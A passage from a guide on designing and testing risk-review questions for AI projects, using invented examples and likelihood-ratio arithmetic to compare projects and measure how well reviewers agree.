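| Dated baseline | "existing tools" | "[named public model] and a search engine on 1 December 2026" |
| Amount | "significantly" | "how many more of the 40 networks" |
| Evidence | "in your view" | "attach the results and say how many attempts you made" |

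Together, these give the pattern "Compared with [baseline] on [date], how much more often can [actor] complete [task] using this system, and what evidence shows it?" The office should fill in the actor, task and baseline before sending out the form, because an applicant who chooses them can pick a weak attacker or a strong baseline.

Greene and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to rate the risk and explain what could be harmed and how. If one reviewer imagines a stolen copy of a model and another imagines a laboratory accident, the same rating of 4 means different things. Greene and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers background facts about possible attackers, such as roughly how many people already know a technique.

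To write a question about intent, the author should first work out what lie a malicious applicant would tell and which fact that applicant would struggle to supply. The question should then follow the pattern "Attach [record] from [a source you do not control] showing [fact]." To choose which record to request, the office needs to estimate how many malicious applicants and how many honest ones would fail to provide each.

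| Record | Honest applicants who fail | Malicious applicants who fail | Likelihood ratio of failing | Likelihood ratio of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| Client reference confirmed by phone | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.125 |

In these invented figures, a missing registration is about as suspicious as a missing reference. But a confirmed reference cuts the odds of malice to an eighth of what they were, while a registration barely lowers them because most malicious applicants can register a company. Requiring the reference also turns away four times as many honest applicants as requiring registration.

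Questions about context should cover who gets access, what the developer monitors and what it can undo. Each should ask for names or numbers, such as which organisations will have access, how many minutes it takes to respond to an alert and how many hours a shutdown takes. For example, "List every organisation that will have access" is better than "Who will have access?", which a developer could answer with "trusted partners".

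### Ten questions rewritten

The old questions below are typical of review forms. The new ones are original to this reference, and nobody has tested them on real projects yet.

| Old question | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| Could this be misused? | Which tasks on the attached list of harmful tasks can the system complete with the tools and access it will have in this project? |
| Could it help someone make a weapon or attack a network? | (a) Which steps on the attached weapons list would it make easier for someone without specialist training? (b) Can it send a command to a machine you do not own without a person approving that command? |
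| Is there a significant risk of harm? | What is the most serious harm with at least a 1 in 100 chance of happening within a year of approval? List the steps that would lead to it. |
| Is the model highly capable? | How many of the attached test tasks did it complete, and how many did [named public model] complete on [date]? |
| Does the project increase existing risks? | Of 100 people with [stated training], how many more would complete [task] with this system than with [baseline] on [date]? Give a range and your evidence. |
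| Is your purpose legitimate? | Attach a record, from a source you do not control, showing that you already do the kind of work you want the system for. |
| Are the users trustworthy? | List every organisation that will have access. Who confirmed the identity of each one, and how? |
| Do you monitor the system? | When staff last triggered an alert on purpose, how many minutes passed before someone responded? Which of the system's actions does the monitor not record? |
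| Are appropriate safeguards in place? | In your last test, how many of 100 harmful requests got past the safeguards? How many of 100 similar harmless requests did the safeguards block? |
| Could you stop the system if something went wrong? | How many hours did your last shutdown rehearsal take? What would stay in other people's hands afterwards? |

Several of the replacement questions ask for two facts. This isn't confusing if the form has a separate space for each fact, because the reviewer can then see which one is missing.

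The new questions also take longer to answer. An office can limit the work by asking a few factual questions first, such as whether the system can send commands to outside machines or whether the public will be able to download its weights. Most small projects would answer no to both and skip the questions about test results. Every question, not only the one about uplift, should allow the answer "not known" and leave space to say what it would take to find out.

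### Three projects, two forms

A software company wants to publish the weights of a general coding model. A university hospital is adapting a public model to summarise medical records. An AI developer plans to give 60 vetted security firms a version of its model with fewer safeguards. All three projects are invented, and their teams answer honestly.

| Question | Coding model | Medical records | Vetted access |
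|---|---|---|---|
| Old: Could this be misused? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old: Is your purpose legitimate? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old: Do you monitor the system? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old: Are appropriate safeguards in place? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New: Can it send commands to machines you do not own without approval? | Yes, once a user connects it to tools | No, it can reach only the hospital's records server | Yes |
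| New: How many of 40 test networks did it break into? (The best public model broke into 12.) | 14 | None, because it cannot run commands | 26 |
| New: Who will have access? | Anyone | 35 named clinicians | 60 named firms, each with a confirmed client reference |
| New: How fast did someone respond to the last test alert? | No alerts from downloaded copies | The next working day | 10 minutes |
| New: What would remain after a shutdown? | Every downloaded copy | Summaries already in patients' files | Flaws that the firms have already found |

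The old form gives the reviewer no way to tell the projects apart. Someone could use the coding model to write malicious software, a leaked summary could expose a patient's illness, and a vetted firm could employ a thief, so the answer to the first question is yes for all three. The coding company can also truthfully say it monitors its system, because it monitors the copy on its own servers.

The new answers lead to three different decisions. The coding model broke into two more networks than the best public model, a difference of 5 percentage points. With only 40 networks, the 95% interval runs from −15 to 25 points, treating the two sets of attempts as independent. So an office that tolerates at most 15 points of added risk should not approve an irreversible release. It could ask for a test on 400 networks, which would narrow the interval to between −1 and 11 points, within the limit,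 if the success rates stayed the same. The company should run that test on a version it has retrained to attack, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

The hospital's project needs no security review beyond a check of its network settings. But its last answer points to another danger. A wrong summary could stay in a patient's file and mislead a doctor, so the reviewer should pass the project to the hospital's patient-safety and privacy staff.

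The vetted-access model has by far the largest uplift, 35 points with an interval of 15 to 55. It is also the only one of the three whose users the developer knows and can cut off. A reviewer might approve it for the 60 firms if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and asks for approval again before adding more users. Reviewers using a form with questions only about capability would have ranked this project as the most dangerous of the three, and with questions only about users they would have approved it without much thought.

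### How answers combine

A reviewer with several answers can multiply the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio of each one, but only if the answers are independent among dangerous projects and among safe ones. Take an office where 1% of projects are dangerous. The odds are 1 to 99. If a project gets a yes on three independent questions with ratios of 3, 4 and 5, the odds become

(1 ÷ 99) × 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 ÷ 99 = 0.606

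and the chance of danger is 0.606 ÷ 1.606 = 37.7%.

| Answers so far | Independent questions | Last two questions repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| First yes | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Second yes | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| Third yes | 37.7% | 2.9% |

The right-hand column applies if all three questions ask for the same fact in different words. "Can it find unknown flaws?", "Can it attack well-defended systems?" and "Has it reached the developer's cyber threshold?" come close to this, because one strong hacking ability produces a yes to all of them. A reviewer who treated the three answers as independent would think the project more than twelve times as likely to be dangerous as it was.

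Most questions partly overlap, so the second question's ratio should be calculated using only the projects that answered yes to the first. For example, a first question might get a yes from 60% of dangerous projects and 20% of safe ones, a ratio of 3. A second question might have a ratio of 4 across all projects, but among those that answered yes to the first, it gets a yes from 50% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the safe ones, a ratio of only 1.25. Two yes answers then have a combined ratio of 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, which raises a 1% chance that a project is dangerous to 3.6%. Multiplying 3 by 4 would have given 10.8%.

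Many offices flag a project when it gets enough yes answers, without multiplying anything. The number they require matters a great deal. The table assumes 1,000 projects, 10 of them dangerous, and three independent questions, each answered yes for 60% of the dangerous projects and 15% of the safe ones.

| Flag the project if | Dangerous projects flagged | Safe projects flagged | Chance of danger after a flag |
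|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer is yes | 9.4 of 10 | 382 of 990 | 2.4% |
| At least two are yes | 6.5 of 10 | 60 of 990 | 9.7% |
| All three are yes | 2.2 of 10 | 3 of 990 | 39% |

If ten questions each independently flag 15% of safe projects, and any yes triggers review, the form would flag 80% of safe projects (1 − 0.85¹⁰). An office that keeps adding reasonable questions under that rule will eventually have a form that again flags nearly every project.

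Some answers, such as whether the developer can withdraw the system, shouldn't go into the multiplication because they don't change the chance that the system is dangerous. The office can instead use the answer about withdrawal to set the limit for full review, for example a 10% chance of danger for projects that can be withdrawn and 1% for those that can't.

### Testing the questions before relying on them

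An office can test a form as a laboratory tests a new diagnostic kit, by trying it on cases whose status it already knows. Greene and colleagues recommend including clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk projects as benchmarks. One way to run such a test is as follows:

1. Collect files on known safe projects and known dangerous ones, in the same format and at about the same length.
2. Include safe projects that sound alarming, such as a defensive security tool, and dangerous ones that sound dull.
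3. Mix the files with ordinary applications so that reviewers don't know which are tests.
4. Have at least two reviewers answer every question alone, before any discussion.
5. Calculate the agreement and the likelihood ratio for each question separately.
6. Rewrite or drop the weak questions, then test the new form on files that nobody used while revising it.

The fourth step needs different people because one reviewer answering twice may not reveal that people read a question differently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews suggest that different people interpret a word like "likely" very differently, while each person interprets it fairly consistently, although some studies dispute that consistency.

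The next table shows invented results for 20 dangerous and 40 safe files, with kappa as the measure of agreement.

| Question | Yes, dangerous | Yes, safe | Likelihood ratio | Kappa | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be misused? | 20 of 20 | 39 of 40 | 1.03 | 0.0 | Drop it |
| Is the risk significant? | 13 of 20 | 13 of 40 | 2.0 | 0.2 | Rewrite it |
| Can it command outside machines without approval? | 14 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 7.0 | 0.8 | Keep it |
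| Is the applicant less than two years old? | 12 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Drop it |

"Is the risk significant?" is worth rewriting because reviewers disagree about what it means, and a clearer version might have a higher ratio. Rewriting the question about the applicant's age won't help, because reviewers already agree on the answer and it is only weakly related to danger.

Low agreement can also come from missing information. *RoBuster*, a study in which raters answered set questions about possible bias in medical trials, found that 83% of disagreements arose when one rater gave an answer and the other marked "No Information". An office should check whether both reviewers found the relevant fact in the file before blaming the wording. If one of them missed it, the form may need to ask the applicant for it directly.

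A question that always gets the same answer is usually a waste of time, unless that answer is no and a single yes would matter enormously. For example, "Does the project recreate an extinct virus?" is worth asking even if the answer is no for every file for ten years. The office can add a made-up file where the answer is yes and check that reviewers notice.

### When few dangerous cases exist

Most offices have confirmed no dangerous projects, or only two or three. They can still measure how often a question raises a false alarm, because safe projects are plentiful. Sharma and colleagues did this with their AI screen for biology papers. They gave it 500 random papers that their keyword filter had excluded and another 500 from a site with little biology. The average scores were 0.020 and 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 5.

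Those were easy cases, since few of the papers had anything to do with dangerous organisms. A harder test would use harmless work on frightening subjects. The same screen flagged a paper on how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, a legitimate subject for public health research. A test on safe papers alone also cannot show how many dangerous ones a screen would miss.

An office can build substitute cases to test its questions. Past incidents and near misses are the most realistic, provided each file contains only what the applicants knew beforehand. For example, a file on the Australian mousepox experiment should describe a plan for a rodent contraceptive and leave out the result. Random audits of applicants who answered no will slowly add real cases.

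One relatively easy way to test questions is to use pairs of files. The review office copies an ordinary application and changes one fact to make the project dangerous, such as removing the step where an engineer approves each attack. The answer to "Can the system attack without an engineer's approval?" should change from no to yes, while answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. If reviewers give the same answer to the approval question for both files, they have overlooked the change or the question is too vague. This tests whether reviewers can use a question to identify a known danger, but it doesn't measure how common that danger is among real projects.

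Results from so few cases need wide margins of error. If all five dangerous files in a test get a yes, the question's measured sensitivity is 100%. But a question that catches only 55% of dangerous projects would still catch five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Even with 20 dangerous files, the ratio of 7 in the table above has a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 18.5, so a yes would raise a 1% chance of danger to somewhere between 2.6% and 16%. Offices could narrow that range by sharing their test files and results.

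Until better figures exist, an office should use the questions only to decide which projects to examine first. It should not print a precise probability next to each application, since applicants and managers would probably trust the number too much.

### Retesting as models improve

A good question becomes less useful as ordinary software gains the abilities it covers. In the invented test, 70% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones could command outside machines without approval. If ordinary office software gains this ability, those shares might become 95% and 60%, and the ratio between them would fall from 7 to 1.6 even with the same wording. The office could then narrow the question to machines outside the user's own organisation, or ask what the system can do once it reaches them.

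An office should repeat the test whenever a new public model overtakes the one named in its baseline, not just once a year. At the same time, it should update the date and model in the uplift question and keep the old baseline in a second question. Reusing some test files each time shows whether a change in results comes from the questions or the files. The office should replace any leaked file, because applicants can learn from it which answers trigger a review, and a language model used as a reviewer may have seen it in training.

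An office can drop a question from the form if reviewers keep reaching the same conclusion. Greene and colleagues suggested making better biosecurity the default for work on psychoactive compounds, after finding that participants recommended it for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time. Likewise, if an office's reviewers demand an approval log for every agent with network access, the office can make the log a standing condition. Reviewers then need to discuss it only when an applicant asks for an exception.
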